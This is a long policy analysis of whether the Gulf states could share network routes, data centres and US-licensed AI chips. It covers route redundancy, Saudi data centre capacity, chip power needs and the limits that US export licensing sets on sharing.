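A lasting arrangement would need routes that no single event could cut at once. Two cables count as one route if they share a strait, a landing station or a line of towers. Customers often cannot tell when this happens, because telecom companies lease capacity from each other. A bank that buys from two companies may be relying on the same fibre for both. Cable owners also treat detailed route data as confidential. The six governments would have to make operators disclose their routes, at least to whoever runs the link.

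The networks also have to connect at the borders, under contracts that let one carry another's traffic onward. Networks automatically exchange lists of the internet addresses they can reach, and each uses these lists to choose paths. A Saudi company connected to a Kuwaiti one will normally announce only the routes to its own customers. To carry Kuwaiti traffic on to Europe, it has to sell a service called transit. Without a transit contract, an intact fibre between the two countries would be of little use to Kuwait if its sea cables failed.

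If the contracts and equipment are in place, networks usually reroute traffic within minutes. If the remaining routes are too small to carry it all, routers discard the excess, which may include hospital records as well as films. Governments would therefore need to agree in advance which traffic takes priority, and whether a state that has lost its own cables may displace its neighbours' ordinary traffic.

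Repairs need similar preparation. A repair ship must get permission to enter the waters where the fault is, find the break, and stay still while the crew works, which makes it an easy target. e-Marine, the UAE company responsible for repairs in the Gulf, had five ships in March 2026, but only one was inside the Gulf. If Hormuz closed, that ship would have to handle every fault inside the Gulf. The six GCC states could give repair ships advance permission to enter their waters, and keep a second ship and spare cable inside the Gulf, but an agreement among them would not bind Iran. The International Cable Protection Committee recommends fast permits, and sees a case for governments and industry to plan extra protection for repair crews in a conflict.

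### Losing one of three routes

Suppose the Gulf states together send 12 Tbps abroad over three equal routes: one through Hormuz, one across Saudi Arabia to the Red Sea, and one through the eastern UAE and Oman. Each carries 4 Tbps. If one fails, the other two must carry 6 Tbps each, so every route needs a capacity of 6 Tbps. The states must therefore pay for 18 Tbps of capacity to keep sending 12 Tbps when any one route fails, and no route should normally be more than two-thirds full.

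If the network must carry all its traffic after losing any one route, two routes could each be only half full, while four could each be three-quarters full. More routes therefore make the spare capacity cheaper, provided the routes really are separate.

Whether the network can carry all its traffic after losing a route depends on how its capacity is divided, as well as on the total. Suppose the same 18 Tbps consisted of 9 Tbps across Saudi Arabia, 6 Tbps through Hormuz and 3 Tbps through Oman, with a load of 12 Tbps. Losing the Omani route would leave 15 Tbps, enough for all the traffic. Losing the Saudi route would leave 9 Tbps, and a quarter of the traffic could not be carried. For the network to withstand the loss of any one route, total capacity minus the largest route must be at least as large as the load.

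Shared hazards make the result worse, as they do with shared electricity reserves. If the route through Oman used cables in the same waters as the Hormuz route, one attack could break both. In the equal case, that would leave 6 Tbps, half of what the states need. Increasing capacity from 9.6 to 18 Tbps would therefore add far more resilience by opening a new path than by enlarging the biggest existing one.

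### Cables in service and under construction

The table lists the main systems relevant to a Gulf link. Its information on who owns AAE-1 comes from Noon Post. Dawn's *The Hormuz digital chokepoint* mentions the Ooredoo-led project.

| System | Owner or leader | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE-1 | Group including Ooredoo, center3, e& and Omantel | Southeast Asia to Europe, with Gulf landings | In service |
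| FALCON | GCX | India and the Gulf to Sudan and Egypt | In service; Kuwait reported a Red Sea cut in September 2025 |
| GBI | Gulf Bridge International | All the Gulf countries, including Iran | In service |
| TGN-Gulf | Tata Communications | Gulf to global networks | In service |
| Grid fibre | GCCIA, for the six governments | Overland along the electricity link | In service; Batelco announced its lease renewal in February 2026 |
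| Fibre in Gulf | Ooredoo | Within the Gulf and through Hormuz | Under construction in November 2026 |
| SEA-ME-WE 6, Gulf extension | Telecom consortium | Oman, UAE, Qatar and Bahrain, then overland across Saudi Arabia | Expected in 2026, now delayed |
| 2Africa | Consortium led by Meta | Around Africa, with a Gulf branch | Red Sea work on hold in March 2026; Gulf branch unfinished |
| Raman | Google and partners | India to the Red Sea, avoiding Hormuz | On hold in March 2026 |

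Microsoft also plans to spend more than $400 million on submarine and overland connections across the Middle East by 2030. Companies are paying for much of the new capacity for their own reasons. The six governments jointly own only one system in the table, the grid fibre, and it was not built to replace submarine cables.

SEA-ME-WE 6 is especially relevant because its planners have already combined a sea cable to Bahrain with a land crossing of Saudi Arabia. They chose the Gulf route to avoid the Red Sea, but the war later reached the Gulf too.

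### Would the neighbours depend on Saudi Arabia instead?

Gulf states that send traffic across Saudi Arabia to avoid relying on a strait could come to rely on the Saudi government instead. Qatar has reason to worry, because its only land border is with Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia closed that border in June 2017, when it and three other Arab states cut relations with Qatar, and kept it closed until January 2021. The Saudi government could also order a telecom company to disconnect a neighbour. The Saudi lines are vulnerable to foreign attack as well, and most lead to the Red Sea, where repairs have taken five or six months.

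The objection is weaker if the Saudi route is added to existing routes. Qatar would be safer with the Hormuz cables and a large Saudi route than with the Hormuz cables alone, even if it trusted neither very much. It would become dependent on the Saudi route only if its companies gave up their other contracts for cheap Saudi capacity, which would be commercially tempting. Governments can guard against that by requiring each state to keep enough capacity outside Saudi Arabia to carry its essential traffic with every Saudi route switched off.

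The UAE and Oman could probably already meet such a minimum from their ocean coasts. Kuwait would have to rely on Iraq and the sea. Qatar and Bahrain would benefit most from a new cable along the Gulf to the UAE, where traffic could continue overland to Fujairah, avoiding both Saudi territory and the strait. The Gulf extension of SEA-ME-WE 6 would provide the first part of that route, so its delay is a setback for Qatar and Bahrain, which have the fewest alternatives.

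If the Gulf states owned the network links jointly, as they do the electricity link, a state that deliberately disconnected would breach an agreement with five other governments, but joint ownership could not physically prevent it from disconnecting.

### Signs that the link is working

Outsiders could check for progress on the digital link without seeing the confidential proposal. The link would be in place if:

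- the governments published an agreement that names an operator and guarantees each state a minimum capacity;
- every state had at least three routes, and an independent engineer had confirmed that no single event could break two of them;
- telecom companies had signed transit contracts at each border, and published spare capacity in Tbps for each route;
- repair ships held permits in advance, and the operator published the number of days from each fault to its repair;
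- operators switched off a main route on purpose during a busy evening, and outside measurements showed no fall in the affected state's traffic.

By early December 2026, no government had announced any of these. The planned switch-off would be the most convincing evidence, because it would test the routes, the contracts and the spare capacity together.

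## Finding sites and power for shared data centres

The digital link would let the Gulf states connect to one another's computers, but sharing computing power also requires data centres with spare capacity. Saudi Arabia has about 467 MW of data centre capacity in 2026, roughly 3% of the 14 GW that Alswaha offered in October.

### What the 14 GW consists of

The government has described the 14 GW in two ways. In the October speech, as Al-Madina printed it, the government said the kingdom had already made the sites and electricity available. Five weeks earlier, when Alswaha was trying to attract AI companies in Silicon Valley, the kingdom was still planning to develop more than 14 GW of computing capacity, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026). The two descriptions also measure different things if the electrical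 capacity has to power cooling as well as computers.

The September wording is probably more accurate. Saudi Arabia aims to have 3 GW of data centres by 2030 and 6.9 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026). Even if it meets the 2034 target, it will be using less than half of the 14 GW that year. The 14 GW figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on what developers might eventually build. No known public list shows where the sites are or which already have a power connection.

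To meet even the 2030 target, Saudi Arabia would have to add more than 600 MW a year, compared with about 80 MW a year between 2021 and 2026. In February 2026 Alswaha put capacity at more than 440 MW, according to MCIT's *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Advances Global AI Standing* (2026), so the 467 MW reported in October implies an increase of only about 27 MW in eight months.

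### From empty land to a working data centre

Land is the easiest requirement for Saudi Arabia to meet. Connecting it to the grid takes longer, because a large data centre needs its own high-voltage line and a substation to lower the voltage. Al-Kinani's article lists both as challenges, along with large batteries. Thousands of chips training one model can start and pause together, and batteries help smooth the sudden swings in demand, which can disturb the grid.

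The country also has to generate the electricity. Al-Kinani reports that data centres may require an extra 2.5 to 5 GW of generating capacity by 2030. The 3 GW target requires about 2.5 GW of new data centres, so the lower estimate leaves no capacity for cooling or to cover for power plants that are out of service, and would be enough only if the kingdom had surplus plants. Data centres drawing the full 14 GW all year would use about 123,000 GWh, or 14% of what all six states generated in 2025.

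The lines and plants need financing before the data centres start paying for electricity. MEED's *Data centres to drive Gulf utility investment* (2026) reports that Fitch, a credit rating agency, expects this to strain Gulf utilities in 2027, because they will be spending heavily on networks while paying more than 5% interest on debt.

Developers can construct the building while work on the power supply continues. They usually install the chips last, because chips lose value quickly and earn nothing without electricity. They try to sign customers much earlier, because lenders want signed leases. A site with land and power may count towards the 14 GW before it has chips or tenants, but a neighbouring state cannot run anything on it at that stage.

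The UAE's Stargate project, a 1 GW cluster of AI computers, costs $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). At that rate, 14 GW would cost $420 billion. Expanding Saudi Arabia's data centre capacity to 467 MW cost about $14.9 billion, according to Arab News, although much of that capacity is probably for ordinary servers, which cost far less per megawatt.

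### Capacity and projects in late 2026

The Gulf Data Centre Association, an industry body, has the most complete regional count. According to its report, which Al Bayan obtained in November, the six states have 124 data centres with 1,055.5 MW of running capacity (Al Bayan, *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط*, 2026). The table uses the association's figures except for Saudi Arabia's running capacity, which is the government's figure.

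| State | Running | Under construction | Main AI or cloud projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 467 MW | 485.9 MW | Oxagon campus: first 100 MW under construction, up to 1.5 GW announced |
| UAE | 475.8 MW | 416.5 MW | AI campus: first 200 MW due in late 2026, 5 GW announced |
| Kuwait | No separate figure | 171.8 MW | Microsoft cloud region, announced in March 2025 |
| Oman | No separate figure | 53 MW | Yamna's $1.3 billion AI data centre in Salalah, announced |
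| Qatar | No separate figure | 51.2 MW | $20 billion AI venture between Qai and Brookfield, announced in December 2025 |
| Bahrain | No separate figure | 10.1 MW | AWS cloud region, effectively offline since the Iranian attacks |

Subtracting the Saudi and Emirati figures from the regional total leaves about 113 MW for the other four states combined. This estimate is rough because the two sources seem to count differently. Al-Kinani's article puts the Saudi 467 MW at 47% of the total for the Middle East and North Africa. That would make the total about 994 MW, which is less than the association counts in the Gulf alone.

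The projects under construction total 1.19 GW, more than the capacity now running. The association expects them to double the market by 2027 or early 2028, although companies added little in 2026 because of the regional conflict. MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) describes the region's pipeline as almost entirely at the design stage. The two accounts are compatible because builders have started on only a small part of the 19 GW pipeline, which consists of 14 GW in Saudi Arabia and 5 GW in the UAE.

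Saudi Arabia's main developer is Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched in May 2025. Humain plans more than 6 GW of computing capacity and says it is on schedule despite the war, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Sources told the newspaper that Humain wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Stargate's price per megawatt, that would buy only about 83 MW.

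Humain and DataVolt, a Riyadh-based data centre developer, have started building the first 100 MW at Oxagon, an industrial city in the NEOM development on the Red Sea coast. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) puts the planned campus at 1.5 GW, while TradeArabia's *HUMAIN, DataVolt to develop 100MW of NEOM AI Data Center* (2026) describes the 100 MW as part of a 360 MW data centre. The data centre is probably one part of the campus. NEOM expects the first 100 MW to enter service in 2028, according to 金融界's *NEOM工业城数据中心一期，约100兆瓦，预计2028年投用* (2026).

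Some existing Saudi capacity is unlikely to be available to neighbours. In early 2026 the Saudi data and AI authority opened Hexagon, which Asharq Al-Awsat's *King Salman Era Marks Saudi Shift from Digital State to AI Sovereignty* calls the world's largest government data centre. Its main purpose is to store and process Saudi national data.

**The UAE.** Khazna, the country's largest operator, has 286 MW running and 360 MW under construction. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus includes Stargate UAE, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other American partners. In mid-November the association still expected Stargate's first 200 MW to start running by the end of the year.

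Under the target schedule, G42 and its partners would then add 250 MW every quarter. Each year they would build nearly as much capacity as all six Gulf states have today, so delays seem likely. The association's figure of 416.5 MW for the whole country is less than Stargate's planned 1 GW, so it seems to include only the parts of Stargate closest to completion.

**The four smaller markets.** Kuwait has by far the most capacity under construction of the four. The Microsoft and Qai announcements predate the war, so their timetables may have changed. Barakat (2025), an analyst at S&P Global, describes the four as selling submarine cable connections, cloud services and disaster recovery (keeping copies of systems ready in case the originals fail). They could therefore serve as backup sites in a shared system even if they never have many AI chips.

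### How many AI chips 100 MW can run

Humain's latest agreement with Nvidia makes it possible to convert power into chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives two phases:

- 14 MW for about 6,000 B300 chips, or 2.3 kilowatts per chip;
- 70 MW for about 21,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips, or 3.3 kilowatts per chip.

Each figure includes the electronics around the chip, but it is unclear whether it includes cooling. If it does not, and if cooling and electrical losses add 30% to the computers' own consumption (plausible in a hot climate), a site that receives 100 MW has about 77 MW for computers. That is enough for about 33,000 B300 chips or 23,000 Vera Rubin chips.

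If Humain's figures already include cooling, 100 MW would run about 43,000 or 30,000 chips instead. A buyer should ask whether a seller's megawatts measure the electricity entering the site or the electricity reaching the computers, because in this example the difference is nearly a quarter of the chips.

With the same allowance for cooling, 14 GW could run about 3.2 million Vera Rubin chips. Humain's largest announced purchase is up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, split between Saudi Arabia and the United States. The offered sites could power more than five times that number.

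### What makes a good site

A data centre runs day and night, so small differences in electricity prices add up. Al Bayan gives estimated prices of $0.07 per kilowatt-hour in Abu Dhabi and $0.11 in Dubai. At those prices, electricity for a site drawing 100 MW all year would cost about $61 million in Abu Dhabi and $96 million in Dubai. The gap helps explain why Abu Dhabi now has 64% of the UAE's data centre capacity, after years in which the two emirates had similar amounts.

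Getting power early can be worth more than getting it cheaply. If each of the 23,000 Vera Rubin chips, with its share of the surrounding equipment, costs $40,000 and lasts five years, the equipment loses about $184 million of value a year. Leaving it idle for six months while waiting for a substation would cost $92 million, more than two and a half years of the difference in electricity costs between Abu Dhabi and Dubai.

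Solar power is cheap in the Gulf but needs batteries or another source at night. The Abu Dhabi campus is to use nuclear, gas and solar power, according to Middle East AI News' *Middle East data centre growth to outstrip global markets*. At full size it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), so it would require a large expansion of the national power system.

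**Heat and water.** Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Operators can remove the heat by evaporating water, which saves electricity, but most fresh water in the Gulf comes from desalination plants that use a lot of energy themselves. Sealed cooling systems use much less water but more electricity, especially in summer, when the outside air is hottest and demand for air conditioning is also high. Coastal sites can use seawater, but it causes corrosion and requires more complicated pipework.

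Distance from users adds little delay to AI services. A request from Muscat to Oxagon and back might travel 6,000 kilometres through fibre, which takes about 30 milliseconds. A user waiting several seconds for an AI model to write an answer would not notice. When training a model, the distance between the engineers and the machines matters even less. Payments and industrial control systems may need faster responses, and a remote site depends on long cables that can break.

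**Exposure to attack.** Before the war, developers could treat the Gulf as safe and build close to users and existing power lines. Two people told Reuters that the Stargate site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Oxagon is much farther from Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so it would have more warning of an attack, but it could still be hit. Yemen's Houthis have also repeatedly attacked ships farther south in the Red Sea.

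### One large campus or many smaller sites

Data centres on one large campus can share a high-voltage connection, a cooling system and a security force. A single campus is also better for training the largest AI models, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections within a campus are much faster than connections between cities. Saudi Arabia has a further reason to build near its own power plants. Its converter station can send at most 1,200 MW to the rest of the GCC, less than a tenth of the 14 GW. The country could use the power at home and send its neighbours the computing results over fibre.

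Kuwait would benefit most from that arrangement. It has been buying electricity from other Gulf states to meet summer demand, yet companies there are building 172 MW of data centres. Placing computing in Saudi Arabia instead would reduce the load on Kuwait's own grid during heatwaves.

The argument for spreading capacity is that one attack or power failure could shut down an entire large campus. The UAE had committed to a single campus of 26 square kilometres, but six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that it was revising the plan. Four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centres around the country. Officials were also considering underground halls, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details.

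This is strong evidence because the UAE had invested so much in the original design. But the sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final decision or what the changes would cost. More sites mean more substations, staff and places to defend. Two of the sources expected construction of the first phase to continue at the original location, with added protection.

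A sensible compromise would be to concentrate training, which can wait after an interruption, and spread out everyday services such as hospital and payment systems, which need to keep running. For those services, each state would want capacity at two distant sites, preferably in different countries. If the varied sites Saudi Arabia offers are all within its borders, its neighbours would still need backups elsewhere.

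### Will there be enough customers?

Customers have already taken much of the capacity now under construction in the UAE. Khazna has allocated all of its 360 MW to users, according to Al Bayan. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI also signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services. Regional funds are reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round for OpenAI of $20 billion to $30 billion. If they do, OpenAI's demand for Gulf computing will be a weaker sign of independent demand, because Gulf money will be helping to finance the company.

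The Saudi commitments are smaller and less firm. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* reports that Nebius, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 MW at Oxagon, half of the first phase. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer would take another 50 MW under Humain's agreement with Nvidia. This seems to be a separate deal, since Humain aims to deliver that capacity in June 2027 and Oxagon opens in 2028. The American customer's deal also depends on a final agreement. Together, the two customers would use up to 0.7% of the 14 GW.

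Developers expect much more demand from abroad. Rajit Nanda, DataVolt's chief executive, predicts that Saudi Arabia will become one of the world's largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026). This prediction has a real basis because data centre developers in Europe and the United States struggle to get power connections and planning permission. G42's chief executive also presents AI services as a possible UAE export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The two countries are therefore competing for many of the same foreign customers, and the UAE has little reason to fill Saudi data centres before its own.

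The war has also made it harder to attract data-centre customers to the Gulf. Some customers who left AWS's damaged regions may not return. Customers will probably fill most of the capacity now under construction, since developers can slow later phases if they don't find tenants. Public evidence falls far short of showing demand for 14 GW.

It is even less clear how much the neighbours would use. None of the known customers for the new Saudi sites is another Gulf government. Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar and Oman may need only modest amounts of power, because a government can run many of its services on a few thousand chips. A reserved block of 20 or 30 MW could therefore matter a great deal to a small state but barely affect the business case for a 1.5 GW campus.

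### Signs that this step is done

The Saudi government could make its offer much easier to judge by publishing a list of sites, with the capacity of each in megawatts and the date the grid operator will connect it. Outsiders could then check satellite images for substations and cooling equipment there. A useful first milestone is about 950 MW of running capacity, which Saudi Arabia would reach by finishing everything now under construction. If an independent count still finds much less than that in 2028, the 3 GW target for 2030 will be out of reach.

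For the data centres to be shared, at least one other GCC government would have to sign a contract reserving a stated amount of capacity at a named site, and then run a real service there. It would also need a working backup at a second site with a separate power supply. New buildings alone would only show that Saudi Arabia had expanded its own industry. As of early December 2026, Saudi Arabia has offered sites and developers have started building, but no GCC government has announced such a contract.

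## Obtaining AI chips that neighbours may also use

Saudi Arabia controls its own land and electricity, but it needs American permission to import the most advanced AI chips. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of them. Factories in Taiwan make the chips, but US export law also covers foreign goods that depend on American technology, including practically every leading AI chip from outside China. The law still applies after the sale, so US rules govern where an AI chip in Riyadh may go next, even if a Saudi company owns it.

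### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences. It sets rules by country group and requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to countries in group D:4, which raise concerns about missile technology. All six GCC states were in that group until July 2026, when BIS removed the UAE.

The exporter, such as Nvidia or a company that builds servers with its chips, normally applies. The application lists the goods, the quantity, the company that will receive them, the end users and the purpose. If BIS approves 10,000 chips for one company's data centre in Riyadh, that company may need new permission to send any of them to another country (a "re-export") or to another company in Saudi Arabia (an "in-country transfer").

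BIS can also attach conditions to a licence. It can tie the chips to a named building, forbid resale, require security measures, restrict who uses the machines and demand regular reports. US law keeps individual licences confidential, so outsiders usually learn the conditions only if the government or the buyer reveals them.

### The permissions for Humain and G42

Humain and Nvidia announced their partnership in May 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025), but the main permission came on 19 November 2025, when the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced chip. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says that both companies received approvals for that amount, and Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) confirms that the figure applies to each, although some reports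 could be read as giving the two companies a combined 35,000.

The 35,000 permitted chips are a small quantity by the standards of Saudi plans. At 2.3 kilowatts per chip, the figure in Humain's later agreement with Nvidia, they would need about 80 MW, or 0.6% of the 14 GW that Alswaha offered. On the same day as the permission, Humain announced its plan for 600,000 Nvidia chips and agreed with AWS to install up to 150,000 AI chips, including Amazon's own Trainium, according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025).

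The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", Bloomberg reported. The department did not publish these requirements, and people familiar with the approvals declined to describe the security conditions, according to Hawkins in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. The public therefore knows how much computing power each company may buy, but not whether a customer in Kuwait may use it.

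### Better terms for the UAE

In July 2026 the United States gave the UAE much easier access. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can now receive advanced AI chips there without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces;
- G42 and its cloud business, Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

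The rule does not limit the quantity these buyers can obtain. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, including state-owned companies and government contractors. A company can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. BIS said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

G42 and Core42 have only temporary approval, which expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, gives the date as 10 April, but the published rule has 6 April. In the rule, BIS expects the two to "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again, but it does not explain what becoming a U.S. company would involve.

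The war with Iran helped the UAE's case. BIS credited the country with a key role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) linked the change to the UAE's growing importance in US strategy towards Iran. The rule also implements an AI agreement the two governments made in May 2025.

### What Saudi Arabia has received

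Saudi Arabia gained nothing from the July rule, so exporters still need licences to supply Humain. Some chips have arrived, however. In August 2026 AMD, the network equipment company Cisco and Humain announced that systems with AMD's MI355X chips were running in Saudi Arabia and serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). No known public record shows how many chips these systems contain, or how many Nvidia chips Humain has received under the 2025 authorisation.

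EconoTimes reported that Humain planned to start installing the 27,000 chips from its October agreement with Nvidia in the last quarter of 2026, with the Vera Rubin chips among them following in 2027. The authorisation limits computing power to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, rather than limiting the number of chips, so the plan would exceed it if one Vera Rubin chip counted as more than about 1.4 GB300s. Nvidia advertises the Vera Rubin as more than twice as fast as the GB300. Humain's suppliers will therefore probably need another licence for the later chips, unless they already have an unannounced one.

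The American customer's 50 MW would leave only about 12,000 of these chips for everyone else, including Saudi users and their neighbours.

No company in Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain or Oman is publicly known to have received an authorisation of similar size. For those states, renting large amounts of advanced computing from Saudi Arabia or the UAE may be quicker than obtaining their own chips.

### The November 2026 rule on remote use

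Until recently, American export controls restricted Chinese companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips but let them rent the chips in other countries over the internet. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

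On 19 November 2026 BIS narrowed the gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that already serve them have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

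The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, an H100, released in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, and a B300 has about 60,000. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s or 200 B300s. Two hundred B300s need less than half a megawatt, so one medium-sized Chinese customer could take a Gulf data centre over the threshold.

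BIS also adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work between them and copy data to one another so that they operate as one. Suppose data centres in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Oman each rent 80 B300s to the same Chinese company. Each supplies 4.8 million TPP, well below the threshold. If BIS treats the three as linked, together they supply 14.4 million TPP and need a licence.

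The Saudi proposal could create this kind of system. A cable alone between two data centres would probably not be enough, because the definition requires them to share work and data. But if the Gulf states operate their computing as the single system Alswaha described, one member's Chinese customers could become a licensing problem for all of them. Operators would have to track such customers across all six countries, or keep the machines that serve them separate.

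The UAE's special status would not help here, because the July approvals do not override end-user and end-use rules, and BIS placed the new control among those rules.

### Moving, renting or jointly running the chips

**Moving chips to another state.** If Humain wanted to send 1,000 GPUs to Bahrain after a data centre failed there, it would normally need a US licence, even for a loan. It could send them to an approved user in the UAE without one, if the conditions on its original licence allowed it. The UAE approvals cover only deliveries to and within the UAE, so chips already there could not be sent to Bahrain on the same terms. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that exporters need a licence to supply a company with a Chinese parent, even one in the UAE, according to a legal article on Mondaq.

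A Kuwaiti ministry that rented GPUs in Riyadh would use them remotely and never possess them. BIS has long advised that such use is not an export, and the November rule does not restrict customers from GCC states unless they have a parent in Macau or an embargoed country. The general rules therefore seem to allow remote use. Humain's confidential licence could still be stricter, but its partners do not act as if foreign use were forbidden. AMD and Cisco advertise customers outside the kingdom, and at a US–Saudi investment forum in Washington, Amazon announced its plan to serve customers worldwide.

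The position in the UAE is less certain. Chips are licence-free there only if *all* end users are on the approved list, and a Kuwaiti ministry is not on it. BIS's earlier advice suggests that a remote customer is buying a service and is not an end user of the chip, but the July rule does not address remote customers. An Emirati company would be wise to ask BIS before reserving a large block of GPUs for a neighbouring government.

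If the six Gulf governments set up a joint computing authority, like the one that runs their electricity grid, and it took possession of Humain's chips, BIS would probably treat this as a transfer to a new end user. The authority would then need its own licence. It could not rely on the UAE's exemption for government agencies, because that excludes even the UAE's own state-owned companies.

The authority could avoid much of this by leaving the chips with Humain and only booking time on them for its members. The outcome is less clear if the authority's engineers administered machines inside a Humain building, since they would control the chips without owning them. The published rules have no category for a body belonging to several governments, so its founders would need a written answer from BIS. Renting from the existing licensed companies looks like the easiest way to share the chips.

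### The arguments over wider access

American officials worry mainly about China. Buyers could secretly resell chips there, or a data centre could rent them to a Chinese company through an intermediary. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security argues that Chinese users could train models that help with weapons, spying and cyberattacks. It therefore requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers, and threatens import restrictions or tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

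Sharing makes those checks harder because Humain can investigate a Kuwaiti telecom company that rents 500 GPUs but may not know who rents them from that company. A contract that forbade resale and gave Humain access to usage records would reduce this risk considerably. A government running hospital software on a reserved block of GPUs poses much less danger than a reseller with hundreds of anonymous customers, and BIS could reasonably treat the two differently.

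Gulf governments and American companies argue that trusted buyers should have more access. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the UAE ambassador to Washington pointed to Emirati investment in American data centres and chip factories. BIS values UAE investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. The UAE has also promised to protect American technology from diversion, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The Commerce Department also argues that exports help keep the United States dominant in AI. A region that builds its data centres around American chips is less likely to buy Chinese ones.

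The United States has also weakened its own case for strictness. It approved sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report carried by Arab News (*US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports*, 2026). Gulf buyers can fairly ask why they should face tight limits meant to keep chips from Chinese companies when Washington lets such companies buy them directly. BIS could reply that a licensed sale lets it choose the chip and the buyer, while secret resale doesn't. This is a good reason to require inspections and reports, but a weaker reason to stop a neighbour's hospitals from using the machines.

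Politics may matter more than either argument. Jensen Huang, who had personally promoted Nvidia to Gulf leaders, lost his job as chief executive in November 2026 after a scandal that raised concerns about Chinese spying. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the remote-use rule the first policy response. Members of Congress then pressed for further chip controls in the annual defence bill, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reported. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the existing Gulf deals rest on agreements between governments and should survive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington research centre, expected Nvidia to honour them but focus more on checks on how buyers use the chips.

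### Chips from other suppliers

Humain's partners include Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and AWS, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Buying from several companies protects it against shortages or high prices at any one of them, but all four are American and need the same government's permission.

Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series, would be the main alternative outside American control. They are less efficient, so they use more electricity for the same work, but this could matter less to Saudi Arabia than to most buyers because it is offering abundant electricity. However, engineers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, and Chinese manufacturers may have few chips left to export after supplying customers at home.

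The legal and diplomatic consequences would probably be worse still. BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules, because it believed their makers had used American technology without permission. A Gulf company that installed them might also lose access to Nvidia and AMD chips. For Humain and G42, which have built their plans around American chips, that loss would far outweigh the benefit of using Chinese ones. A smaller state could use Chinese chips for a separate national system, but connecting that system to shared American machines would give Washington another reason to object.

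### How to tell whether neighbours can use the chips

The clearest evidence would be a statement from BIS or Humain that the Saudi licences allow customers from other GCC states, including any limits on which customers qualify. BIS could also publish an opinion on whether remote customers in the UAE count as end users. Neither step would require publishing the full licence.

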